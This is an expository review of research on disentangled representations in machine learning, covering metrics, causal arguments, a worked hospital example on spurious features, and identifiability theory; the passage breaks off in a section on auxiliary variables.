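# Disentangled representations and robustness to distribution shift: the causal argument and its evidence

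## Disentanglement, spurious features and distribution shift

A disentangled representation encodes data so that each property that varies between examples has its own coordinate. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, give the example of face photographs, with separate coordinates for face size, hairstyle, eye colour and expression. Models often do worse under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differ from the data they were trained on. Disentangled representations attract interest partly because many researchers expect models that use them to be less affected by this shift.

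### From image to prediction

A robot might look at a 3D-printed object and have to decide whether its gripper can hold it. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns that list into a shorter one of, say, ten numbers, called the representation or latent code. A prediction head, a small and often linear model, turns the ten numbers into the answer.

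A linear probe has the same form as a linear prediction head, but researchers use it to test what information a representation contains. They freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier on the representation to predict a known property of the images, such as whether the object is red. If the probe does well on new images, the representation carries information about colour that a weighted sum of its coordinates can recover. This does not show whether the robot's own prediction head uses colour.

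Shape, position and colour are factors of variation, meaning properties of the process behind the images that can change. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), who give the robot example in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, point out that a robot needs to know an object's shape and position to grasp it, but not its colour. They also imagine a 3D printer that can print certain shapes only in some colours. Suppose the gripper can hold cylinders but not cubes, and the printer makes most cylinders red. In training, redness then predicts whether the gripper can hold an object almost as well as shape does. Colour is a spurious feature here because this link need not persist elsewhere. Shape is a core feature because a new printer can change which colours go with which shapes, but not which shapes the gripper can hold.

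### The definition

The true factors c = (c₁, …, cₙ) produce an image x = g(c), which has the representation z = r(x). The representation is therefore a function of the factors, z = r(g(c)). The Jacobian of this function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j, ∂zᵢ/∂cⱼ, is the rate at which coordinate i changes with factor j when the other factors are held fixed. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) calls a representation disentangled if this Jacobian is diagonal up to a permutation, which means that, once the coordinates are in the right order, each one responds only to its own factor.

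An object's size s and brightness b can illustrate the difference between disentangled and entangled codes. The code (5b, log s) is disentangled. It swaps the order of the factors and transforms each one separately, and the definition allows both. The code (s + b, s − b) is entangled because all four of its partial derivatives with respect to s and b are nonzero. It still preserves all the information, since half the sum of its coordinates is s and half their difference is b.

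The definition is hard to apply to some factors. Derivatives are undefined for a factor such as shape, which jumps from cube to cylinder, so there the definition can only say that a change in one factor should change one coordinate. Angles are also difficult because, as Eastwood and Williams note, a single normally distributed coordinate cannot capture a factor that lies on a circle, and trained models tend to spread a viewing angle over several coordinates that resemble its sine and cosine. Researchers also use different definitions, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) remarked in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no single formal definition was widely accepted.

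### Independence, separability and invariance

Statistically independent coordinates are not necessarily disentangled, though people often treat the two properties as the same. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2, which are also independent standard normals, but each mixes both factors. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any independent factors with a density, normal or not, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the distribution unchanged. Disentanglement does not imply independence either, because if two factors are correlated in the data, a perfectly disentangled code has correlated coordinates.

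Classes are linearly separable when a flat boundary in the space of codes divides them, for instance the graspable objects from the rest. Such a boundary depends on a weighted sum of all coordinates, so if an invertible linear map mixes the coordinates, one can adjust the weights to get the same classification. One therefore cannot tell from separability whether the code is entangled. Nor can one tell from how well a linear model recovers the factors themselves. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a linearly mixed code from which a linear model recovers every factor perfectly, yet which gets the worst possible disentanglement score. A disentangled code may also fail to separate the classes linearly. If the gripper can hold only medium-sized objects, no single threshold on a size coordinate separates the graspable objects from the rest.

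A representation that is invariant to colour discards it, so changing the colour leaves the whole code unchanged, whereas a disentangled representation keeps colour and confines it to one coordinate. The invariant code would be enough if Suter and colleagues' robot only had to grasp objects, but the robot may next have to point at all the red ones, which requires colour. One seldom knows at training time what the later tasks will be, which is roughly why Eastwood and Williams recommend disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little as possible.

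### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

Around 2019 most methods for learning disentangled representations without labels were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. Its encoder gives each coordinate a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ instead of a single number. The model then draws zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard normal noise, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from the noisy code. Training maximises

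L = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder assigns to image x, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to an image given code z, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution that is usually an independent standard normal for each coordinate. The first term is high when the decoder, given codes drawn from q(z|x), finds the original image probable. The second term is a penalty based on D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) departs from p(z). For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the coordinate is pure noise and carries no information about the image. Encoding information therefore incurs a penalty, so the model does it only where it improves the reconstruction enough to offset that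 penalty.

*FAVAE* (2019), which extends the method to sequences, gives log p(x) as L plus the divergence between q(z|x) and the true distribution of codes given the image. A divergence is never negative, so L is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

Nothing in this objective refers to factors of variation. Suter and colleagues observe that any invertible scrambling of the code gives the same reconstruction, provided the decoder unscrambles it first. The β-VAE adds pressure by weighting the penalty:

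L_β = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), usually with β > 1.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, compare the latent coordinates to noisy channels whose capacity is penalized more heavily as β rises. They trained two models on images of a blurry dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The model with β = 1 spread these two factors over four coordinates, while the model with β = 150 used two.

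Any rotation of a β-VAE's latent coordinates would hold the same information, so their alignment with the factors needs an explanation. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that the model gains by encoding some factors more precisely, because they matter more for reconstructing the pixels, and that it can do so only by giving different factors different coordinates, because the encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately. In a test, they gave a simplified model the true factors of simple white shapes on a black background and gradually increased the amount of information it could encode. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the reconstructions showed only position. They also showed scale by 7.3 nats, the identity of the shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. This supports the claim that some factors are more useful to the decoder than others, but it is weaker support for the claim that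 an encoder would find the factors from pixels, because this model was given them. A high β also makes reconstructions poorer.

### The DCI score

Measuring how disentangled a trained model is requires a metric and a dataset whose true factors are known. Eastwood and Williams proposed a widely used set of three metrics called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). To compute them, one first trains a predictor for each factor, with the code as input. The predictors give an importance Rᵢⱼ, the contribution of coordinate i of the code to predicting factor j. With lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, the importance is the size of the weight. With a random forest, an average over many decision trees, it is the share of splits that use the coordinate.

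Dividing the importances of coordinate i by their sum gives proportions Pᵢⱼ, and with K factors the disentanglement of that coordinate is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

which is one minus the entropy of the proportions. A coordinate that matters for one factor only scores 1, and a coordinate that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The scale is stricter than it looks: with two factors, a coordinate that is 90 per cent about one and 10 per cent about the other scores 0.53. The overall score D averages over coordinates and gives unimportant ones little weight. Completeness does the same sum for each factor and asks whether a single coordinate captures it. Informativeness is the prediction error, where lower is better, though Eastwood and colleagues later turned it round so that 1 is the best value throughout.

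The choice of predictor makes a large difference to the disentanglement score. Eastwood and Williams tested a β-VAE on computer-drawn teapots that varied in pose and colour, and it scored 0.66 with lasso and 0.90 with random forests. The plain VAE scored 0.67 and 0.86, so raising the penalty weight to β = 6 improved disentanglement very little in that experiment.

Researchers still use the D score, though its faults are now better known. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, apply an extended version of it to features from interpretability methods, which try to find readable concepts inside trained models. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove that D still approaches 1 as the sample grows when a code keeps some independent factors perfectly and drops the rest. Only informativeness reflects the loss. Their simulations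 match this only in part, since one plot shows a perfect score with nine of ten factors gone and another shows a steady decline. They also show that a perfect code can score below 1 when one factor is a function of another. Oversized codes, in contrast, inflate the score. For a linearly entangled code, D rose from about 0.42 with one and a half coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten. A high D is therefore good evidence of disentanglement only when informativeness is also high and the code is modest in size.

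### Causes, confounders and interventions

In most collected data the factors come tied together. Träuble and colleagues use pictures of people, in which foot length and body height correlate strongly. Neither need cause the other, since age and sex influence both. One can write the situation down as a structural causal model, a set of equations that says how each variable arises from its direct causes and some noise:

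foot length = f₁(age, sex, noise₁)
body height = f₂(age, sex, noise₂)
image = g(foot length, body height, noise₃)

with age and sex drawn from the population. Age and sex are confounders, common causes that make two variables correlate although neither acts on the other.

An intervention sets a variable by force, or replaces the equation that produces it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. In a graphics program that draws these people, setting everyone's foot length to 30 centimetres replaces the first equation but does not change the distribution of heights. Selecting only the people whose feet already measure 30 centimetres gives a group that is taller than average. In symbols, p(height | do(foot = 30)) = p(height), whereas p(height | foot = 30) differs from p(height). Suter and colleagues build their account on this case, in which factors may share confounders but do not cause one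 another.

A model that learns from such pictures may well merge the two factors into one "size" coordinate, as Träuble and colleagues warn. Merging them loses little for people like those in the training set, but a short person with long feet is harder to place on that coordinate.

### Four kinds of shift

Suter and colleagues show that in such a model the mechanism that turns factors into an image, p(x|c), stays the same when the distributions of the factors change. The shifts below are all of that sort: the new data come from the same mechanism with a different p(c). (If someone replaces the camera, the mechanism itself seems to change, but one can count the camera as a further factor.)

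The mildest kind of distribution shift changes only how often each value of a factor occurs. For example, one object in ten might be red during training and six in ten after the shift, while the mix of shapes within each colour stays the same.

A correlation shift changes the relationship between two factors, or between a factor and the label the model has to predict. Suppose half of the printed objects are red and half blue, and half are cylinders and half cubes, both before and after the shift. In training, 90 per cent of red objects are cylinders and 90 per cent of blue objects are cubes. After the shift, colour and shape are unrelated. A prediction head that labels red objects as cylinders and blue objects as cubes is right 90 per cent of the time in training and 50 per cent of the time after the shift.

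Unseen combinations are a more severe shift because they never occur in training, although each value in them does. Träuble and colleagues tested models on rendered scenes that paired a large object with a small viewing angle, a combination that had zero probability in training. They call this extrapolation, but each size and each angle had appeared in other pairings.

The last kind involves values outside the training range. If an encoder is trained only on objects between 4 and 10 centimetres wide, the training data do not determine what its size coordinate should be for an object 20 centimetres wide.

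Outside the laboratory, different kinds of distribution shift usually occur together. If a model is trained on pictures of adults and then applied to pictures of schoolchildren, the frequencies of foot lengths and heights change, the relation between the two probably changes, and some heights are below any in the training data.

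## The argument from disentanglement to robustness, premise by premise

Researchers expected disentangled codes to be more robust to such shifts before most methods for learning them existed. In *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observe that light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact to form an image, so that one object's shadow may look like the edge of another. These factors tend to change independently, and only a few of them change from one moment to the next. A representation that separates them should therefore be "significantly more robust" to the variation in natural data. They state this as a belief, without a proof or an experiment. They also list a related assumption, that what a model learns about one factor mostly carries over to new settings of the others. For example, a model that has learned to tell cups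 from bowls in daylight should not have to relearn this for lamplight.

Later authors restated the reasoning in causal terms, which makes its assumptions easier to examine.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use weather stations in Austria and Switzerland as an example. Altitude A affects average temperature T. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so P(A) differs between them, but high places are cold for the same physical reasons in both, so P(T|A) hardly changes. One can write the joint distribution in two ways:

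P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T|A) = P(T) · P(A|T).

The first product follows the causal direction, and moving from Austria to Switzerland changes only its first term, P(A). In the second product both terms generally change, because P(T) and P(A|T) = P(T|A) · P(A) / P(T) both depend on P(A). For more variables, the causal version is the product of P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ and each term is one mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues call this product the disentangled factorisation and the alternatives entangled. They use these words for ways of factorising a distribution, which differs from the sense in which a code is disentangled if it has one factor per coordinate, although the argument relies on a connection between the two.

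Their principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that the mechanisms neither influence nor inform one another. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls the two halves of this principle "influence" and "information". Influence concerns interventions, such as building new stations on mountain tops, which does not alter how air cools with height. Information concerns what one can infer. A list of station altitudes, for example, does not help anyone work out the rate of cooling. Schölkopf and colleagues make the second half precise by writing each mechanism as a string of bits and requiring that compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. The variables themselves may still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are.

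From the principle they derive a hypothesis called sparse mechanism shift: small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the mechanisms in the causal factorisation. They illustrate it with a finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Many pixels change, but the only causal variables that change are the positions of the finger and the cube. If somebody dims the lights, one variable changes, and every pixel may change as a result.

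### Suter and colleagues' robustness score

Suter and colleagues call the structure in the foot-length example a "disentangled causal process", in which factors may share confounders but do not cause one another. The label a model has to predict may be one of the confounders.

They then ask how far a learned code moves when somebody changes a factor that it ought to ignore. Take a set L of coordinates that should capture the factors I, and a set J of nuisance factors. Fix I at some value and average the coordinates over everything else. Then also force J to a particular value and average again. The distance between the two averages is the disagreement due to J. The calculation takes the largest disagreement over all values of J, since Suter and colleagues care about the worst case, and averages it over the values of I. They call the result EMPIDA, for expected maximal post-interventional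 disagreement, and define the interventional robustness score as

IRS(L | I, J) = 1 − EMPIDA(L | I, J) / EMPIDA(L | ∅, all factors).

The denominator is the largest deviation from the average code when every factor may vary. A score of 1 means J has no effect, and 0 means no robustness. For example, let size and brightness vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let a coordinate equal size plus one tenth of brightness. With size fixed, setting brightness to 0 or 1 moves the coordinate by at most 0.05 from its average. With both factors free, it can move by 0.55, so the score is 1 − 0.05/0.55, or about 0.91. If the coordinate were instead an equal mix of size and brightness, the score would be 0.5.

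Suter and colleagues applied the score to five models trained on images of simple objects that varied in shape, scale, orientation and position. Its rankings often differed from those of older metrics. The β-TCVAE, a relative of the β-VAE that encourages statistically independent coordinates, had the best robustness score of the five (0.72) but the worst disentanglement score by Eastwood and Williams' method (0.16). Suter and colleagues attribute the low disentanglement score partly to the model having few active coordinates. In another model, the DIP-VAE, one coordinate tracked scale almost linearly and ranked in the top 18 per cent by Eastwood and Williams' measure. It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for robustness because changes in position or orientation also moved it considerably. Measures that compare one coordinate with one factor at a time can miss such effects when they are rare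 or add up over several factors.

The score evaluates only the code, so a coordinate that perfectly encodes a spurious feature would get a score of 1. Suter and colleagues did not test whether predictions based on these codes stay accurate after a shift.

### The five premises

None of these works sets out the argument as a list, but to get from disentanglement to accurate predictions after a shift one seems to need all of the following:

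1. The data come from separate mechanisms, each of which can change without the others.
2. A distribution shift changes few of these mechanisms.
3. A learner can recover the factors from raw data, each in its own coordinate.
4. A prediction head trained on that code relies on the core features.
5. Core features are enough for good predictions.

Recovering the factors is a separate mathematical problem, with impossibility theorems and ways around them, so we assume for now that a learner has solved it.

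### Are the mechanisms separate?

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, asserts that the correct causal factorisation always yields independent mechanisms. Read strictly, that makes the claim true by definition, but it leaves open whether the features people want in separate coordinates are the variables of such a factorisation. A smile, for instance, involves the mouth, cheeks and eyes, and it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on the smile and leave the eyes alone. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to state general conditions under which coarse variables, which summarise many finer ones, have well-defined interventions.

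Their pragmatic answer is that the right level of detail depends on the tasks and the possible interventions. A model needs variables that support the causal claims relevant to its use, and these need not be the ultimate constituents of the scene. This seems reasonable for the factors in most disentanglement research. An object does not change when an observer walks around it, and exceptions are rare enough that people experience them as optical illusions.

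### Does a shift change only a few of them?

Researchers often assume sparse shifts instead of testing for them. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies causal models to social surveys, uses a prior that favours small probabilities of a mechanism changing. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that a given mechanism differs between two contexts with probability below one half, on the grounds that this commonly holds when shifts come from interventions. Sparsity is plausible for an experiment that changes one thing, but two hospitals or two countries can differ in many ways at once.

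How sparse a shift looks also depends on which variables are recorded. In the earlier example of foot length and body height, going from adults to schoolchildren might change only the distribution of age. If age is not recorded, the distributions of foot length and height both change, and so does the relation between them. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes the underlying changes, which it calls intrinsic, from the observed ones, which hidden confounders and sample selection can distort. It also offers a partial remedy. If two variables keep shifting in the same pairs of contexts, there is likely a hidden mechanism behind both. Adding age to the model would make the shift sparse again, but only if a learner can infer age from the picture.

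Even when few mechanisms have changed, it may be hard to tell which ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers features that reach a model through a data pipeline. A feature's distribution may shift because people behave differently or because the pipeline broke and delivers stale values. The paper compares two methods of predicting how the shift affects the model's performance, each of which simulates a change in one mechanism. Each method was accurate only when the mechanism it simulates was the only one that had changed.

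The best support for sparsity comes from experiments on deliberate actions. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (Alimisis and Diou, 2025) trains on pairs of images from before and after an action, such as opening a drawer. It represents the action by the difference between the two images' codes, and requires that this difference involve few coordinates and not depend on the scene. On Causal Triplet, a benchmark of such pairs, the method did considerably better than the baselines on unfamiliar data, with both synthetic and real images. But an action is a much tidier change than the difference between two datasets, so this result supports the hypothesis where it was already most plausible.

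A shift that is sparse in its causes may still be hard to handle. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls a shift "sparse" if it affects a limited part of the image, such as a new background behind a cow, and "dense" if it can affect the whole image. New lighting would be sparse for Schölkopf and colleagues because it changes one cause, but dense in this paper's sense because it can alter every part of the image. The paper's theory needs stronger conditions for dense shifts, including a limit on how far the changed variable moves outside its training range. Small changes can also be harmful if they fall in the wrong place. The theory excludes a smudge on the top stroke of a 7 that makes it look like a 1, because the rest of the digit is not enough to tell them apart.

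### Which features does the head use?

Suppose a hospital wants to predict from X-rays whether a patient has a lung disease. The label Y is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the two are equally common. A core feature c is +1 if the lung shows a shadow and −1 if it does not, and it matches Y 80 per cent of the time. A spurious feature s is +1 if the image comes from a portable scanner and −1 otherwise. The hospital uses this scanner mainly for ill patients, so s matches Y 95 per cent of the time in training. A second hospital uses its portable scanner mainly for healthy patients, so s matches Y only 10 per cent of the time there. The two features are independent given Y.

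This is a disentangled causal process with Y as the confounder. Only one mechanism, P(s|Y), differs between the hospitals. If the encoder is also perfect and its code is (c, s), then all of the argument's assumptions about the world and the encoder hold.

By Bayes' rule the log-odds of illness in the training data are

ln [P(Y = 1 | c, s) / P(Y = −1 | c, s)] = c · ln(0.80/0.20) + s · ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.386c + 2.944s.

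With enough training data, logistic regression converges to these weights, and no other head has a lower expected log-loss on the training distribution. Since 2.944 is larger than 1.386, the sum always has the sign of s, and the shadow affects only the model's confidence, which is 98.7 per cent when c and s agree and 82.6 per cent when they disagree. The head is therefore right for 95 per cent of patients at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. A head that used c alone would be right for 80 per cent at both.

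Now entangle the code. Let u = (c + s)/2 and v = (c − s)/2, so that c = u + v and s = u − v. Substituting gives

1.386(u + v) + 2.944(u − v) = 4.330u − 1.558v.

Disentangling the code leaves each patient's log-odds unchanged, so it changes neither the predictions nor their accuracy, before or after the shift.

What it offers is an easier repair. Someone who knows that the choice of scanner is a local habit can set the weight of s to zero, and accuracy at the second hospital rises from 10 to 80 per cent without any new data. Deleting a weight does not work on the entangled code. If one removes v, accuracy there becomes 45 per cent, counting ties as coin tosses, and if one removes u it becomes 15 per cent. The entangled head can be just as good, but both of its weights have to become 1.386 to match the repaired one. (For the yes-or-no answer alone, it would be enough to make the weight of v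 positive, which is hard to guess without knowing how u and v were made.)

| Head | Weights on c, s | Same head on u, v | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted at the first hospital | 1.386, 2.944 | 4.330, −1.558 | 95% | 10% |
| Weight of s set to zero | 1.386, 0 | 1.386, 1.386 | 80% | 80% |
| Refitted at the second hospital | 1.386, −2.197 | −0.811, 3.583 | 5% | 90% |

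When the head is trained on the training data alone, a sparsity penalty favours whatever predicts best there, which here is the scanner, so it can't automate the repair by selecting the core feature. Suppose the penalty added to the average log-loss is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. For λ between about 0.12 and 0.45, the best head keeps s and gives c a weight of exactly zero. Below that range it uses both features, and above it, neither. No value of λ makes it keep c and drop s. *Causal Regularization* (2019) recommends stronger regularisation than predictive accuracy alone would suggest when one wants a causal model, but it describes its assumptions as oversimplified and says the recommendation does not solve the hard problems of causal inference.

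An imperfect encoder makes the problem worse. If it misreads the shadow in one image out of ten, the recovered c matches Y only 74 per cent of the time and its weight falls to 1.046, while s keeps its full weight. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) finds a similar effect where the core features cause the label. In that case, a linear model can give zero weight to the other features if the core ones are measured exactly, but noise in those measurements makes the other weights non-zero. The paper also suggests adding noise to the features believed to be spurious so that the model relies more on the core ones, though this requires someone to identify which features are spurious.

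Defenders of the argument can reply that better training data would supply this information. If the data include patients from both hospitals, the relation between s and Y differs between them, and methods such as invariant risk minimisation are designed to find features whose relation to the label stays the same. Data from interventions also help. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that models lose more accuracy under interventions when their representations of different variables are more statistically dependent on each other in the interventional data. Its training method, RepLIn, penalises that dependence and improved accuracy under intervention on synthetic and real data, for images and text.

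Simply mixing interventional data into the training set is less efficient. Suppose the first hospital chose the scanner by coin toss for a fraction α of its patients. Across all its patients, s would then match Y with probability 0.95 − 0.45α, and its weight would fall below that of c only once α exceeded one third. This may be why a method that treats the interventional data separately has an advantage. In all these replies, however, the head learns which features to trust from additional environments, interventions or human knowledge, not from the disentangled code, which only makes that information easier to use.

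### Are core features enough?

The repaired head gives up 15 percentage points of accuracy at the first hospital. Whether that is a good trade depends on the shifts one expects. If s matches Y with probability p at a new hospital, the original head has accuracy p and the repaired one has 0.80, so the original is better wherever p is above 0.80. A shift from 95 to 85 per cent would therefore not justify the repair. Schölkopf and colleagues avoid having to guess p by judging a predictor on the worst case,

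R(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(Y, f(X))],

where 𝒫 is a set of distributions that interventions on the causal model can produce. If 𝒫 includes every value of p, the original head can be wrong for every patient and c alone is the better choice. They warn that the training environments may not cover 𝒫, in which case the additional error may be arbitrarily large.

Discarding s can be wasteful even after a severe shift, because an unstable feature may be very useful if one can learn how it behaves in the new environment. With enough labelled patients from the second hospital, one could refit the head, which would give s a weight of −2.197 and reach 90 per cent accuracy.

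Evidence from tabular data suggests that relying only on core features reduces accuracy, though by varying amounts. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports that Hardt and Kim (2022) found lower accuracy when using only causal variables. The 2023 paper also compared an ordinary rule-based classifier with its own version, which selects features for their invariance, on six real datasets. The invariant version identified more causal features on four of the six, without a drastic difference in accuracy. The ordinary classifier also used some causal features because they predicted well, so the comparison probably understates the accuracy lost by excluding all other features.

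*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) examines a related idea, the Markov boundary, on 3,450 synthetic prediction tasks. This is a smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the label. In theory a predictor needs nothing else, but the study concludes that recovering the boundary exactly is the wrong target for prediction. The boundary is also no guide to robustness, because it can include effects of the label. In the hospital example, it consists of both c and s.

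A fair reply is that most of these comparisons do not test the situation for which people want core features. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) works through a hypothetical prediction of lung-cancer risk in an observational study and then in a clinical trial where the features are correlated differently. The model without causal constraints had lower error than the constrained model on data like the training data, but higher error on the shifted data. Schölkopf and colleagues give a similar reason for basing credit scores on causal features. People can improve a score that uses their address by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably does little for their ability to repay, whereas paying off debts to improve a score probably does help. These illustrations do not measure how often it is worth giving up accuracy for robustness. Suter and colleagues propose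 setting a minimum level of robustness and using the most predictive features that reach it, a compromise that may suit many applications.

### The strong claim and the weak one

People who say that disentanglement helps with distribution shift may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that disentangled models are robust, so a head trained in the usual way stays accurate after the shift. The weak claim is that these models are easier to repair or adapt once someone has noticed the shift.

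*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* comes close to the strong claim when it says that a causal representation "must be robust to downstream tasks under distribution shifts". Schölkopf and colleagues more cautiously "speculate" that a system of autonomous modules should be relatively robust to replacing or modifying one of them.

The hospital example refutes the strong claim as a general rule, though the head does stay accurate in some cases. If s had matched Y only 70 per cent of the time in training, its weight would have been 0.847, below that of c, and accuracy would have been 80 per cent at both hospitals. But the two heads always make the same predictions, so the entangled code would have done equally well, and the robustness would not be due to disentanglement. This equivalence depends on an unrestricted linear head, plenty of data and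 codes that stay exact after the shift. With real images, an encoder that disentangles might also encode unfamiliar combinations of factors more reliably than one that does not, but experiments would have to test this.

The weak claim has a long history too. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) suggested that disentangling would let a learner change only the parts of a model that involve the relevant factors. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) states that only parts of a causal model need adapting after a shift, whereas a non-causal factorisation needs fine-tuning as a whole. Mahajan's doctoral examination slides, *Provably Learning Disentangled & Compositional Models*, present efficient adaptation to sparse shifts as a hypothesis, which seems appropriate.

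The last row of the table shows why disentanglement is attractive. One mechanism has changed, and refitting changes one weight in the disentangled head but both weights in the entangled head. With a hundred factors, refitting would change one weight rather than as many as a hundred, and estimating one weight takes far fewer labelled examples.

Ordinary gradient descent on the head does not exploit this, however. If the entangled code is a rotation of the disentangled one, and training starts from equivalent weights with the same step size, the two heads make identical predictions after every step. The advantage of disentanglement appears only if the learner restricts the update, for instance by freezing most weights or penalising the number that change. Anyone making the repair by hand must also work out which coordinate represents the scanner, because the coordinates are unlabelled.

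Experiments on adaptation speed give the weak claim qualified support. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) found that models with the correct causal structure adapt faster when a shift changes only one or a few mechanisms. It proposed using this speed as a training signal for discovering which variable causes which. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) examined the simplest case, with one cause and one effect. If an intervention changes the cause, the causal model's parameters provably start closer to their new optimum than those of a model that factorises the other way, which explains why the causal model adapts faster. If the intervention changes the effect, either model can have the advantage. In the weather station example, a new set of altitudes would favour the causal model, but a fault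 in the thermometers might not.

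## Theory: when the underlying factors can be recovered from data

The hospital example assumed a perfect encoder. The third premise is that a learner can get such an encoder, or something close to it, from raw data. Whether it can depends on whether the factors are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data, together with some stated assumptions, determines them up to harmless ambiguities such as the order and scale of the coordinates. If the factors are not identifiable, more data does not help, because a wrong answer fits the data exactly as well as the right one.

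### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that independent factors cannot be identified from data alone. For any d > 1 independent factors c with density p(c) = p(c₁) ⋯ p(c_d), there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(c) has the same distribution as c, yet ∂fᵢ/∂cⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j almost everywhere. The 45-degree rotation of two normal variables described earlier is one such map.

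Suppose size c₁ and brightness c₂, measured as deviations from their averages, are independent standard normals, and a generator g turns them into images. Let f rotate (c₁, c₂) by 45 degrees, so that the new factors c′ = f(c) are the rescaled sum and difference of size and brightness. Define a second generator g′(c′) = g(f⁻¹(c′)), which undoes the rotation before drawing the image. Given independent standard normal inputs, both generators produce the same images with the same frequencies. A code that separates size from brightness is disentangled with respect to g but entangled with respect to g′, and images alone give a learner no evidence about which generator made them.

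The proof reduces every other distribution to this case. It replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and converts that into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. It then rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries and undoes the two conversions. The conversions treat each factor separately, so only the rotation mixes them. For example, an object with percentiles of 0.90 for size and 0.50 for brightness has normal values of 1.28 and 0. The rotation gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 for both new coordinates. Raising only the brightness percentile, to 0.90, changes both coordinates, to 0.97 and 0.50.

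*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data. But the result concerns arbitrary datasets, and Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that the task is hopeless in practice. The process that generates real images may have special structure, and a method whose built-in assumptions match that structure may find the right factors, although the methods they tested did not do so reliably. However, it is impossible to tell from the images alone whether the assumptions match.

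Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to separate mixed signals into their sources, had encountered this problem twenty years earlier. If two microphones record different weighted sums of two voices, linear ICA can separate the voices as long as they are independent and non-Gaussian. Independence is no longer enough to recover the voices if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes a 1999 result showing that for any two recordings x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. A method that only looks for independent signals could therefore return x₁, which is still a mixture, as one of the voices.

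### Restricting the generator

One response is to assume more about how the factors produce the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that the factors change the data in orthogonal directions and that every combination of factor values is possible. It derives from these two assumptions that the factors can be identified without labels, paired examples or data from several environments.

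A linear generator shows why both conditions matter. If a unit of size changes the image more than a unit of brightness does, the rotated coordinates no longer act in orthogonal directions, which rules them out. If both change the image equally, the rotated coordinates are still orthogonal, and only the other condition can rule them out. When size and brightness each range from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a square. After the rotation, the square stands on a corner, so an extreme value of one coordinate is possible only with a middle value of the other.

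Real images may not meet these conditions. For example, if an image shows a bright disc on a black background, moving the disc sideways and enlarging it change the pixels in orthogonal directions, but enlarging it and brightening it do not, because both lighten the pixels at its edge. The condition on combinations fails in Träuble and colleagues' training scenes, where large objects never appeared at small viewing angles. Most researchers have instead looked for additional information in the data.

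### Auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen and colleagues suppose that each observation x comes with another observed variable u, and that the factors are independent once u is known:

log p(c|u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(cᵢ, u).

In the earlier example of foot length and body height, u could be age and sex, which explain the correlation between the two. In other settings, u could be a time index, a class label or the sound that accompanies a video.

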